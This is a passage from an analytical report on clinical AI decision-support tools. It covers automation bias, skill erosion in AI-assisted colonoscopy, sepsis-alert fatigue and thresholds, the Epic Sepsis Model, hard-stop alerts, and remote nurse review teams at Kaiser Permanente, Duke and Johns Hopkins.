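These results conflict less than they appear to. Dratsch and Kim and their colleagues examined what happens when the advice is wrong, while Yu and colleagues compared experienced and inexperienced radiologists by the net effect of all the advice. Suppose that over 100 cases a tool leads a junior doctor to eight correct decisions she would not have made alone and five errors she would otherwise have avoided. It leads a senior doctor to four such correct decisions and one such error. Both make three more correct decisions on balance, so experience would not predict the net benefit, even though the tool caused the junior doctor to make five times as many errors. This explanation is only a possibility, but it fits the aneurysm experiment, in which the inexperienced participants had both the largest gains and the most false alarms.

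Seniority also differs from task expertise. A consultant cardiologist is senior to a trainee radiologist but may be worse at reading a chest X-ray, so years of service are only a rough measure of the skill needed to check a particular tool. The radiologists in Yu's study had all specialised in reading images, so years in the job may have added little to the skill they already shared. Gaube compared specialties, which differ much more in training.

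Experts may also reject good advice. Medical Economics reported in August 2026 that people distrusted and overrode algorithmic advice in roughly 75% of studies, even after learning that the advice was more accurate than their own judgment. The effect was strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. The radiologists in Gaube's study are a partial exception, since they disliked the AI's advice but didn't follow it any less. Even so, ignoring good advice was the bigger problem in the experiments that Cabitza and colleagues combined, and limiting access by seniority could make it worse.

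Long experience with the specific task probably does reduce commission errors, at least in reading images. The protection is incomplete, varies greatly among people with similar careers, and may not extend to omission errors. None of these experiments tested nurses with sepsis alerts, so applying the results to them is a guess.

### Whether constant use erodes the skill to check

Even if experts catch more errors at first, a tool they use every day might gradually make them worse at the task. The current debate started with evidence from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and software can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

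Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies performed by 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI software for the procedure. The researchers counted only colonoscopies done without AI, in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. The difference, six fewer patients in every 100, remained after adjusting for other factors.

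This was an observational study with no comparison group, so the software may not have caused the fall in detection. Patients examined without AI after the launch may have differed from those examined before it, or detection may already have been falling. Three months is too short to show whether any loss lasts. Because the AI was off in these examinations, the study did not measure how well doctors catch its errors when it is on. A doctor who finds fewer adenomas alone will probably also miss more of those the software fails to mark, but this is an inference.

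A later trial in Norway found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm. The six experienced doctors' rate was 28.3% before, 26.7% with AI and 27.2% afterwards. The seven inexperienced doctors' rate was 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. Neither group's rate differed significantly between the periods before and after AI use.

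Pedersen and colleagues attribute the disagreement to timing. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided performance, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If this is right, doctors may regain the lost skill once they stop using AI. But a hospital will normally leave its tool switched on, so its doctors could still lose skill as the Polish doctors did.

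The two studies may not disagree. The Norwegian result for experienced doctors is uncertain enough to be compatible with a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the Polish one. The inexperienced doctors were gaining practice during the trial, which could have hidden a loss. Early use of AI may even help some beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) linked training with AI to better performance in later colonoscopies, though it covered only six endoscopists.

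*Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reported that hospitals were introducing safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement. Banner Health, a US hospital system, examines every AI tool before it reaches trainees, according to *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026). This check limits trainees' access, and it rests on the fear that they will never acquire those skills.

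Other hospital leaders are less settled on what to do. In November, Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quoted Eric Poon of Duke Health asking which skills clinicians need to retain. Nabil Chehade of the MetroHealth System in Ohio recalled that surgeons once worried that younger colleagues who had learned keyhole surgery could not open an abdomen when something went wrong. He said the technology eventually improved so much that they rarely needed to. The comparison is encouraging for tasks that a tool can eventually do without help, but less convincing for checking a tool's output, because a hospital needs its clinicians' unaided skill when the tool is wrong.

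If a hospital restricted AI-assisted colonoscopy to five specialists, those five would get the least unaided practice, although the hospital would depend on them to notice the software's mistakes. It could have them do some examinations without AI and track their detection rates. *Augmentation or erosion?* proposes such audits as an idea that still needs testing.

### Which limits a hospital could justify

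Limiting access by seniority alone is hard to defend because it would exclude the inexperienced doctors who gained most from AI in the aneurysm and Norwegian colonoscopy studies. Pedersen and colleagues recommend giving the software to trainees first. The argument for a seniority limit is stronger where a false alarm leads directly to something dangerous, such as an operation. Even then, a hospital could let junior staff see the output and require a senior colleague to approve the operation.

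Task expertise is a better criterion, because a person who cannot do the task unaided has little to check the advice against. A hospital could reasonably let radiologists act on an AI's reading of an X-ray but require other doctors to get it confirmed. It should treat this rule as a minimum, since more than a quarter of the radiologists in Gaube's study rejected none of the wrong advice. The rule is also a problem at night, when an emergency doctor may have no radiologist to ask and the tool might be the best help available.

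The most defensible way to limit access would be to test how clinicians respond to the advice. Yu and colleagues recommend measuring how each radiologist responds to AI in a realistic simulation before deciding whether to provide it. A hospital could show clinicians both correct and incorrect advice on cases like those they treat. The test would need plenty of correct advice, or a doctor who rejected everything would pass.

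A test should also score what the clinician decides to do. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), doctors in training chose the wrong treatment or follow-up to match a wrong AI estimate in 19.4% of the breast imaging cases they had classified correctly. A test that scored only the classification would have missed these errors.

Short tests are unreliable, however. Suppose a test contains ten cases with wrong advice and the pass mark is eight. A clinician who catches 80% of wrong advice in the long run would fail about a third of the time, and one who catches only 60% would pass about one time in six. A longer test would distinguish them better but take more of their time. Clinicians who know they are being tested will probably also check more carefully than they do on a busy ward. The hospital would therefore have to compare test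 results with errors in real care before using the test to exclude anyone.

Training is worth requiring for other reasons, such as teaching staff what a score means, but a certificate is poor evidence that its holder will catch errors. For many tools, a hospital could justify allowing access regardless of experience. If a sepsis alert only prompts a nurse to look at the patient, following a wrong one takes a few minutes, and excluding newer nurses might take the reminder away from those who need it most.

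## Alert fatigue and the cost of too many alerts

A sepsis alert sent to every nurse helps patients only as long as the nurses keep reading it. Alert fatigue can lead a nurse who has dismissed six false sepsis alerts in one shift to dismiss the seventh without opening the chart, even when that patient has sepsis.

Researchers mention alert fatigue far more often than they measure it. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one with a working measure. That review used the number of alerts, which is a supposed cause of fatigue and can rise without any loss of attention. Ray and colleagues would instead look for a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. The baseline matters because some clinicians never paid attention to the alerts. One interviewee in *Experiences of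 Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) said of the record system's alerts, "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there."

### Too many alerts or too many wrong ones

One explanation for alert fatigue is overload, in which clinicians receive more alerts than they have time to assess and so dismiss some that matter. The other is learned disregard, in which clinicians learn from experience that an alert is usually wrong and stop taking it seriously. Cutting the number of alerts should relieve overload even if the remaining ones are no more accurate. Learned disregard can develop from a single bad alert, even on a quiet ward, and only making the alert more accurate is likely to reverse it.

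Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested whether alert fatigue comes from overload or from desensitisation, meaning that people grow used to an alert through repeated exposure. They used the records of 112 primary care doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York City. Between 2010 and mid-2013 these clinicians received almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and about 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. If overload was the cause, clinicians with more work, more complicated patients or more alerts per visit should have accepted a smaller share of their alerts. Desensitisation should instead have made clinicians accept a new reminder less often after its first months.

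The number of patients and visits did not affect whether clinicians accepted reminders. But clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder with each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely with each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. Only six new reminders had run long enough to test for desensitisation, and acceptance fell after an early peak for just one of them, a flu vaccination reminder. Patients who come in late in the flu season have often had the vaccine elsewhere, so that fall may have had nothing to do with fatigue.

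Six reminders are too few to rule out desensitisation. Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

The study also can't separate overload from learned disregard, because it counted uninformative alerts as a form of overload. Ancker and colleagues couldn't check more than a million alerts by hand, so they used repeated alerts as a proxy for uninformative ones. Clinicians who received more repeats were less likely to accept alerts, which could be because they were tired of the extra clicks or because they had learned that repeats were rarely informative. Ancker and colleagues suggest that people may respond to an alarm about as often as responding has proved useful, which is close to learned disregard.

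Ignoring reminders might also cause doctors to receive more of them, including more repeats, if the software shows an ignored reminder again at the next visit. The 30% figure may therefore overstate what a hospital would gain by removing a reminder.

If the figure is roughly right, though, adding reminders can reduce the number that doctors follow. For example, a doctor who sees three reminders per visit, about the median in this study, and accepts 20% of them follows 0.6 per visit. If the hospital adds a fourth reminder, she accepts 14%, or 0.56 per visit. With a fifth, she accepts about 10%, or 0.49 per visit.

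### Choosing a threshold for 1,000 patients

A hospital can reduce false alerts by raising the alert threshold. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and a score has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. It flags 40 of the 50 and wrongly flags 95 of the other 950, so about 30% of its 135 alerts are correct. The table compares this with a higher threshold, at which sensitivity is 60% and specificity is 97%.

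| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 40 | 30 |
| False alerts | 95 | 28.5 |
| All alerts | 135 | 58.5 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 30% | 51% |
| Patients with sepsis but no alert | 10 | 20 |

Raising the threshold removes more than half of the alerts and increases the share that correctly identify sepsis from less than a third to half. But it also doubles the number of patients with sepsis whom the score misses.

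The value of raising the threshold depends on how often staff act on correct alerts. If nurses act on 60% of the 40 correct alerts at the lower threshold, they reach 24 patients. To reach as many at the higher threshold, which produces only 30 correct alerts, they would have to act on 80%. If they already act on more than 75% at the lower threshold, they reach more than 30 patients, so raising the threshold can only reduce the number they reach through alerts. A hospital should therefore find out how its staff respond before it raises a threshold to prevent alert fatigue. The calculation leaves out the time nurses would save on false alarms and the unflagged patients they would notice anyway.

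*Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* (2016) describes the replacement of a rule-based alert that had produced so many false positives that clinicians disengaged. The team wanted the new alert to have a sensitivity of 80%, but chose a threshold intended to avoid alert fatigue and ended up with 76%.

Clinicians may like an alert that rarely fires even if it does not help patients. *Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* reports a randomised trial of one such alert among children with suspected sepsis. Clinicians described the alert as valuable and unobtrusive, and their departments were still using it six months after the trial. The trial found no change in how many patients went into shock or how soon they received antibiotics, but the estimate for shock was very uncertain, compatible with anything from about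 half the odds to more than double.

### What an override rate can show

Most research on alert fatigue relies on override rates, which have been high for decades. Ancker and colleagues cite a 2006 review in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. The clinicians in their own study accepted even fewer alerts, under 1% of warnings about drug interactions and allergies. In *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) combined the available studies of drug interaction alerts and estimated an override rate of 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. The two reviews covered different sets of alerts, so they can't establish a trend, but there is little sign that the problem has gone away.

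Overriding an alert is often the right decision. A doctor may know that a patient has taken two interacting drugs together for years, or that no other antibiotic will work. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) lists duplicate messages, known exceptions and bad timing among the ordinary reasons for overriding, and warns against equating overrides with fatigue or unsafe care.

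A clinician's override rate can be uninformative. Among the 1,000 patients, the lower threshold produces 135 alerts, of which 95 are false. A perfect clinician would override only those 95, a rate of 70%. A colleague who dismissed 95 alerts at random would have the same rate but would ignore about 28 of the 40 patients whom the score had correctly flagged.

Researchers have to judge individual overrides to tell these two clinicians apart. Clinicians usually review the cases against criteria from guidelines and earlier research, although Ray and colleagues found that some studies did not report their method. Only three of the 22 reviews they examined reported whether overrides were appropriate. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. Doctors are unlikely to differ that much, and some of the gap probably comes from the alerts studied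 and how strict the reviewers were. The reasons doctors enter for overriding don't help much. "Will monitor" is common, but a reviewer would have to look for later blood tests to know whether the doctor did.

Even inappropriate overrides can have causes other than fatigue. Ray and colleagues point out that a fatigued clinician should dismiss all kinds of alerts at similar rates. If she dismisses one kind unusually often, she may have misjudged its importance, and a clearer warning might help more than fewer warnings. Clinicians in Ancker's study overrode repeated reminders 88% of the time when they had overridden the first one for that patient, compared with 52% when they had accepted it. Some were presumably sticking to their earlier decision about the patient.

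### The Epic Sepsis Model in 2021 and since

The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model is the best-known case of excessive alerting. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model would score a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

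At the threshold examined, the model generated alerts in 6,971 hospital stays, or 18% of the total, yet it missed 67% of sepsis cases. About 12% of the alerts were for the 843 cases it caught. Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to all but 183 of those patients, so staff would have had to look at 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment the alert might have sped up.

Wong, Otles and colleagues concluded that the sepsis model created a large burden of alert fatigue, but they measured the number and accuracy of alerts, not whether anyone's attention declined. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021) provides better evidence that staff found the alerts excessive. It reports that the university paused them in April 2020 after nurses complained, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 admission. The model may have worked less well on patients with a new disease,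 though even accurate alerts can be disruptive when a hospital is full of very sick people.

Epic defended the model in a statement reported by Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, saying that a higher threshold, with fewer false positives, would be appropriate for attending physicians and nurses. A higher threshold would have reduced the alerts, but the model already missed two-thirds of cases and would have missed even more. Epic and the researchers also defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered an imprecise way to define sepsis.

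The model's performance varied widely between hospitals. Tuttle and colleagues cite tests in which the measure that was 63% at Michigan ranged from 47%, which is worse than chance, to 83%. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) also reported poor results at two county emergency departments.

Epic released the second version in 2022. The first had used antibiotic orders as an input. This is a weakness in an early warning, because a doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already. Hospitals can also adjust the new version using data from their own past patients. In the 2026 validation by Wong and colleagues, the new version did better than the first at all four health systems. With both versions set to catch 60% of cases, 7% to 14% of the old version's alerts were correct, about half the share for the new one.

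That is a real improvement, but staff would still have to assess between 21 and 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis in the next 12 hours. Michigan had the lowest accuracy of the four systems. Wong and colleagues also simulated silencing further alerts about a patient for eight hours after the first. This substantially cut the number of alerts, but most of those left were still false. Silencing should therefore do more to reduce overload than to keep staff from learning to ignore alerts.

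### Ignoring alerts and trusting silence

The same clinician can have both alert fatigue, which leads her to ignore correct advice, and automation bias, which leads her to follow incorrect advice.

At the lower threshold in the example, only 30% of alerts are correct, but almost 99% of unflagged patients are free of sepsis (all but 10 of 865). A nurse who learns from experience will come to doubt the alerts and trust their absence. She may then dismiss a correct alert about one patient because of alert fatigue, and make an omission error by failing to examine another because the score did not flag him. She trusts the absence of an alert too much, because 95% of all the patients in the example would be free of sepsis even if the hospital had no score.

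There is fairly good evidence that clinicians start to ignore alerts when they get too many. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviewed 48 studies of alerts from wearable devices, 30 of which reported mainly negative effects. Frequent false alarms made staff less responsive, and some nurses disabled or avoided alarms. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) warns that doctors can get into the habit of overriding alerts and overlook those that could prevent harm.

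The idea that patients without a sepsis alert get less attention is an inference from the prescribing and mammography experiments described earlier. In those experiments, people missed more problems when software failed to flag them than when they worked without the software. Nobody seems to have tested whether the same thing happens on a real ward. It may not, because a nurse who thinks the score is useless might ignore the absence of an alert as well as the alerts themselves.

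If nurses both ignore true alerts and believe false ones, remedies for one failing can worsen the other. A hospital that urges nurses to take every alert seriously will probably give more unnecessary antibiotics. A higher threshold makes alerts more believable, which should reduce fatigue but may also make nurses quicker to believe the remaining false alerts. It also doubles the number of patients with sepsis who could be harmed because no alert fires.

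### Removing, ranking and redirecting alerts

The safest way to reduce alerts is to remove those that have no effect. At Mayo, 11 of about 1,500 interruptive alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides, according to Al Wahsh and colleagues. One faulty alert prompts nurses to arrange a suicide assessment when a patient's long-term problem list includes a diagnosis such as depression, even if the patient came in for something else.

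Hospitals may leave such alerts running because nobody is responsible for noticing that they have failed. At the Brigham, Khan and Schnipper found that the information systems organisation counted an alert as successful if it worked as designed and gave accurate information. It did not consider acceptance, helpfulness or effects on patients. Staff were reluctant to add alerts, but they changed or retired few of the existing ones.

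Removing alerts can lower the override rate without changing anyone's behaviour. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after it retired irrelevant drug interaction alerts. The rate would have fallen somewhat even if the pharmacists had treated each remaining alert as before, because the hospital had removed alerts that they almost always overrode.

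Severity tiers keep the alerts but reserve the most forceful ones for the most serious dangers. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) reports on a specialty hospital with three tiers. Mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions that triggered them, warnings stopped 54.2%, and reminders stopped just under 1% (517 of more than 52,000). The tiers covered different kinds of error, so alert level can't explain the whole difference. But reminders made up about 42% of all alerts and stopped few prescriptions, so they look like a poor use of attention. A hospital could reasonably move them to a passive display or drop them.

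Hospitals can also limit who receives an alert. Another faulty Mayo alert, about the medications a patient took before admission, goes off when an outpatient clinician opens an inpatient's record. Restricting it to the team treating the patient would have no drawback. Deciding which members of that team should receive an alert is harder. In Ancker's study, nurse practitioners accepted 0.9% of drug warnings and physicians 0.2%, and the gap remained after adjusting for how sick their patients were. Ancker and colleagues suggest that nurse practitioners may have less training in pharmacology and so learn more from the warnings. But the study did not check which warnings should have been accepted, so nurse practitioners might also be more inclined to follow wrong ones.

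Unlike raising the threshold, restricting who receives alerts reduces the number of messages without changing which patients the score flags. If the 135 alerts in the example go to a nurse, a doctor and a pharmacist, they receive 405 messages in total. Sending the alerts only to the nurse removes 270 of these, and the score still flags the same 40 patients with sepsis. But 70% of the nurse's alerts are still false, so she has as much reason as before to disregard them, and no colleague will see the ones she dismisses. If the hospital sends all its alerts to a small review team, each member will see far more false alerts than an ordinary nurse does. Restricting recipients therefore reduces overload for the people left out, but does nothing by itself to stop the remaining recipients from learning to disregard alerts.

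### When software blocks the order

Unlike a forceful warning, a hard stop prevents the clinician from placing the order. It is an access control in the strict sense because it removes the clinician's permission to override the alert.

Brian Strom and colleagues tested a slightly weaker version in Philadelphia in 2006 and 2007 and published the trial in 2010. They wanted to stop doctors from ordering warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding on warfarin much more likely. Their "nearly hard stop" blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. They randomly assigned almost 2,000 clinicians to this alert or to the hospitals' usual practice, in which a pharmacist intervened. According to Penn Medicine, the ethics board at first rejected the trial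 because the new alert seemed so obviously better that denying it to anyone would be unfair.

The alert changed prescribing. After 57.2% of the nearly hard stops, clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, compared with 13.5% of alerts in the other group. But the board ended the trial early, after six months, because four patients had waited too long for a drug they needed, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. Penn Medicine says none of them came to harm.

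The blocking alert fired 194 times and stopped 111 orders, about 85 more than expected at the usual-practice rate. One treatment was delayed for every 21 extra orders stopped. Whether the benefit outweighed the delays depends on how many of the 85 patients would have bled, which the prescribing figures don't measure. Prescribing both drugs is sometimes appropriate. About 300 patients a year at the Penn hospitals received the combination, and Strom gave patients with HIV as an example of when it might be warranted.

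A hard stop protects patients when a clinician would otherwise ignore correct advice, but it also forces the clinician to follow wrong advice, so it suits only the few rules with almost no exceptions. A hospital could not sensibly use one to enforce a sepsis score whose alerts are mostly wrong. In the European Union, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to override the system. As a compromise, Penn has a pharmacist call when a clinician orders both drugs, and the pharmacist can ask why the patient needs them.

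### Doctors who stopped opening an accurate tool

A trial published in Nature Medicine in 2026 gives some reason to doubt the assumption behind these remedies, that clinicians will use a tool if it interrupts them less and is right more often. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes the trial, in which researchers tested SHAKED, a decision support system made from several large language models, in a busy emergency department for four weeks. One unit had the tool and a parallel unit did not, with 1,138 patients across the two.

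Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, and the researchers found no harm to patients, but use fell from 68% to 30% over the study. Use also fell within each shift, as every additional hour at work reduced a doctor's odds of opening the tool by 28%. If a doctor has a 50% chance of opening it at the start of a shift, and the effect is the same every hour, that chance falls to about 21% after four hours and 7% after eight. Patients in both units stayed an average of 4.9 hours.

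Doctors chose whether to open the tool and had no stream of false alarms to dismiss, so this was not alert fatigue in the usual sense. Yesil blames tiredness and the extra work of using another piece of software. Doctors might also have needed the tool less late in a shift, if by then they were mostly finishing care for patients they had already assessed. They were still selective about when they used it, and the odds that they would use it were about three times as high for radiology consultations. A hospital that lets doctors use such a tool should therefore check who still opens it in the last hours of a shift, when a tired doctor may most need a second opinion.

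## Sending predictions to a small review team first

Some hospitals show a model's predictions only to a few trained nurses, who read the patient's chart and decide whether to contact the treating team. This arrangement is the closest hospitals have come to testing limited access in real care. But Kaiser Permanente and Duke, whose programmes are described here, adopted it to reduce alert fatigue, not automation bias.

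### Kaiser Permanente's remote nurses

Kaiser Permanente Northern California, which insures patients and owns 21 hospitals, uses a model called the Advance Alert Monitor to find patients on ordinary wards whose condition is about to worsen. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar et al., 2020) reports that the model uses vital signs, laboratory results, other illnesses and similar data to estimate, every hour, the risk that a patient will die on the ward or need an unplanned transfer to intensive care within 12 hours. It raises an alert when the risk reaches 8%, so a patient at that threshold still has a 92% chance of remaining stable over that period. At this threshold, the model identifies 49% of the patients who deteriorate.

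Kaiser first tried the model in two hospitals, where clinicians could see the scores on a dashboard that refreshed every six hours. When it extended the programme to the other 19 hospitals, it hid the scores from hospital staff and sent the alerts to specially trained nurses who work remotely.

The remote nurse reads the chart and decides whether to contact the hospital's rapid response nurse, who helps patients who suddenly get worse. The rapid response nurse assesses the patient and calls the physician, who may move the patient to intensive care, ask for an urgent palliative care consultation, or both. The remote nurse then checks that these steps have happened. *Advance Alert Monitor Program* (2023), a profile from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, reports that the rapid response nurse has three hours from the alert to act and record the response, and that compliance has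 stayed above 90%.

The arrangement is expensive. Kaiser decided that each hospital needed the equivalent of 4.2 full-time rapid response nurses, which at 40 hours a week each is enough to keep one on duty at all times without regular patients. That is about 88 full-time nurses across 21 hospitals, not counting the remote team. Escobar and colleagues acknowledge that many hospitals could not afford this, since Kaiser spreads the cost of the remote nurses over all its hospitals.

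### Fewer deaths, for uncertain reasons

Kaiser introduced the programme in the 19 hospitals at different times between August 2016 and January 2019, so the researchers could compare hospitals that had it with hospitals still waiting. They worked out afterwards which patients in the waiting hospitals would have triggered an alert. Of these patients, 20.4% died within 30 days, compared with 15.8% of the patients whose alerts led to a response. After adjustment for age, severity of illness, trends over time and other factors, the risk of death was 16% lower with the programme (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%). Escobar and colleagues estimate that the programme prevented three deaths for every 1,000 patients admitted to the wards.

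The study is large and its result encouraging, but Kaiser did not randomise patients. It randomised the order of the first three hospitals and ordered the other 16 by geography and the availability of setup teams. The comparison group also included patients from the year before the first launch, so a general improvement in Kaiser's care could look like an effect of the alerts if the adjustment for trends missed part of it.

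Patients who never triggered an alert were also 6% less likely to enter intensive care once their hospital had the programme, which may reflect such an improvement. Their death rate did not change significantly. Alerts about other patients cannot have directly caused the drop in intensive care admissions, but the additional rapid response nurse might have, or staff might have become better at managing sick patients generally.

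The researchers also looked for changes in care that could explain the fall in deaths, such as more frequent vital sign measurements or different treatments, but found none that were clinically significant. They could not tell exactly what clinicians did after an alert, and they accept that a broad change in the hospitals' culture may have caused the fall.

Even if the programme did prevent the deaths, the study cannot credit the review team. Kaiser compared a package of alerts, remote nurses, rapid response nurses and training with no alerts at all. None of the 19 hospitals sent the same alerts straight to ward staff. The two pilot hospitals had shown scores to clinicians, but the main analysis left them out. (AHRQ's profile mistakenly describes those two as the intervention group, which would make the result look like evidence for showing clinicians the scores.)

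Escobar and colleagues also cite an earlier trial by Kollef and colleagues, which did randomise patients and sent deterioration alerts to a rapid response team. Patients whose alerts reached the team had shorter stays but were no less likely to enter intensive care or die in hospital. That trial was much smaller, so it could have missed a modest effect on deaths.

### Duke's Sepsis Watch

*The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) reports that an earlier pop-up alert at Duke fired more than 100 times a day for some high-risk patients, and that staff cancelled 86% of the notifications. The hospital's next attempt, Sepsis Watch, began in November 2018 and sends its output to one rapid response nurse per shift. The nurse carries a tablet and monitors the emergency department remotely alongside other duties.

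The tablet shows each emergency patient as a coloured card. A black card means that the patient already meets written criteria for sepsis, which the software checks every five minutes. A red card means that a machine-learning model, which runs every hour, gives the patient a score above 60% for the risk of developing sepsis within four hours. Only about 20% of patients above this threshold turned out to have sepsis, so a nurse who read the score as a probability would greatly overestimate the risk.

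The nurse telephones the attending physician (the senior doctor responsible for the patient), who does not see the app. If the physician agrees that the patient needs treatment for sepsis, the nurse moves the card to a treatment list and tracks whether staff complete the recommended tests and antibiotics over the next six hours. If the physician disagrees, the nurse moves the card to a list of screened patients. The nurse is not allowed to diagnose sepsis or start treatment herself.

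*Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* reports an average of about 14 black cards and seven red cards a day. Duke's clinical leaders had agreed that up to four high-risk alerts an hour was suitable for one nurse, and they considered the number of alerts when they set the threshold. A small review team's limited capacity can therefore affect which patients the model flags.

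Unlike the nurses in Kaiser's programme, the Sepsis Watch nurses at first relayed alerts without filtering them, because Duke instructed them to call about every red or black card. About four in five red-card calls would have concerned a patient without sepsis. The nurses began reading the full chart before each call, which nobody had planned, but mainly to prepare for the physician's questions. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports that Duke later stopped requiring a call when the emergency doctors had clearly ruled out sepsis or begun treatment.

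Duke has less evidence on patients than Kaiser does. It planned to compare care before and after the launch, with timely completion of the recommended treatment as the main outcome. It decided against randomising, partly because the few trained nurses might have carried what they learned from one group of patients to the other. Any hospital testing a small review team will face this problem, and randomising whole hospitals would be one way to avoid it.

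A fact sheet reproduced by Sendak and colleagues describes the workflow as effective at improving treatment but gives no figures. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, a later review, also credits Sepsis Watch with an improvement and cites the 62% of patients who received antibiotics within three hours. That figure comes from patients seen between March and August 2018, before the programme began. The review also describes a test at another health system, Summa Health, which assessed the model's accuracy on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments but not the nurses' work.

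### TREWS, which alerts the treating clinicians

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a sepsis model from Johns Hopkins, sends its alerts directly to the clinicians treating the patient. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* summarises how clinicians at five hospitals responded to 31,591 of these alerts over two years. They entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts, and for 73% within three hours, so clinicians evidently don't always ignore alerts sent directly to them.

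One reason may be that TREWS waits for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting, a change the developers made after feedback from clinicians. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary from October 2026, contrasts TREWS with the Epic Sepsis Model, whose alerts staff at one health system acknowledged only 13% of the time in 2023. It attributes much of the difference to the fact that nurses and intensive care doctors helped design TREWS, although it accepts that the two systems differ in other ways.

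Of the TREWS alerts that clinicians evaluated, 38% ended in a confirmed case of sepsis. This looks much better than Duke's 20%, but the clinicians who confirmed the cases seem to have already seen the alerts. If a doctor believed a false alert and recorded sepsis, the alert would be counted as correct. Automation bias could therefore make TREWS look more accurate than it is.

The figures on deaths have a similar weakness. Among 6,877 patients with sepsis, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, according to *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a 2026 review. Adams and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients but did not randomise response times, so faster responses may still have come from wards with more staff, or gone to patients whose sepsis was easier to recognise and treat. The commentary overstates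 this evidence by calling the study a trial that showed reduced mortality.

The relative fall in deaths was 16% at Kaiser and 18.7% with TREWS. These figures can't establish whether the two ways of delivering alerts work equally well, because Kaiser compared hospitals with and without a programme, while the TREWS researchers compared quick responses with slow or absent ones. Research of either kind is scarce. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* found that only three of 11 studies of machine learning sepsis alerts had measured what happened to patients in practice.

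### How much a review team could filter out

At the lower threshold in the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the software flags 40 patients with sepsis and 95 without it. Suppose reviewers read all 135 charts and discard 80% of the false alerts and 10% of the correct ones. The table compares these reviewers with others who rely too much on the score and discard only 20% of the false alerts.

| | No review | Careful reviewers | Over-reliant reviewers |
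|---|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts passed on | 40 | 36 | 36 |
| False alerts passed on | 95 | 19 | 76 |
| All alerts passed on | 135 | 55 | 112 |
| Share that are correct | 30% | 65% | 32% |
| Patients with sepsis but no alert to the treating team | 10 | 14 | 14 |

Careful reviewers do better than the higher threshold in the earlier example, which gave 30 correct alerts and 28.5 false ones. They may find something in the chart that the score misses, such as a doctor's note explaining that a fast pulse is due to pain. But to spare the treating team 80 alerts, they have to read 135 charts, which takes more than 22 hours at ten minutes each.

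Over-reliant reviewers achieve very little. The treating team still receives 112 alerts, only 32% of them correct, and is not told about four patients with sepsis whom the software had flagged. Reviewers who trust the score this much would probably also discard fewer correct alerts, but even if they discarded none, the share of correct alerts would rise only to 34%.

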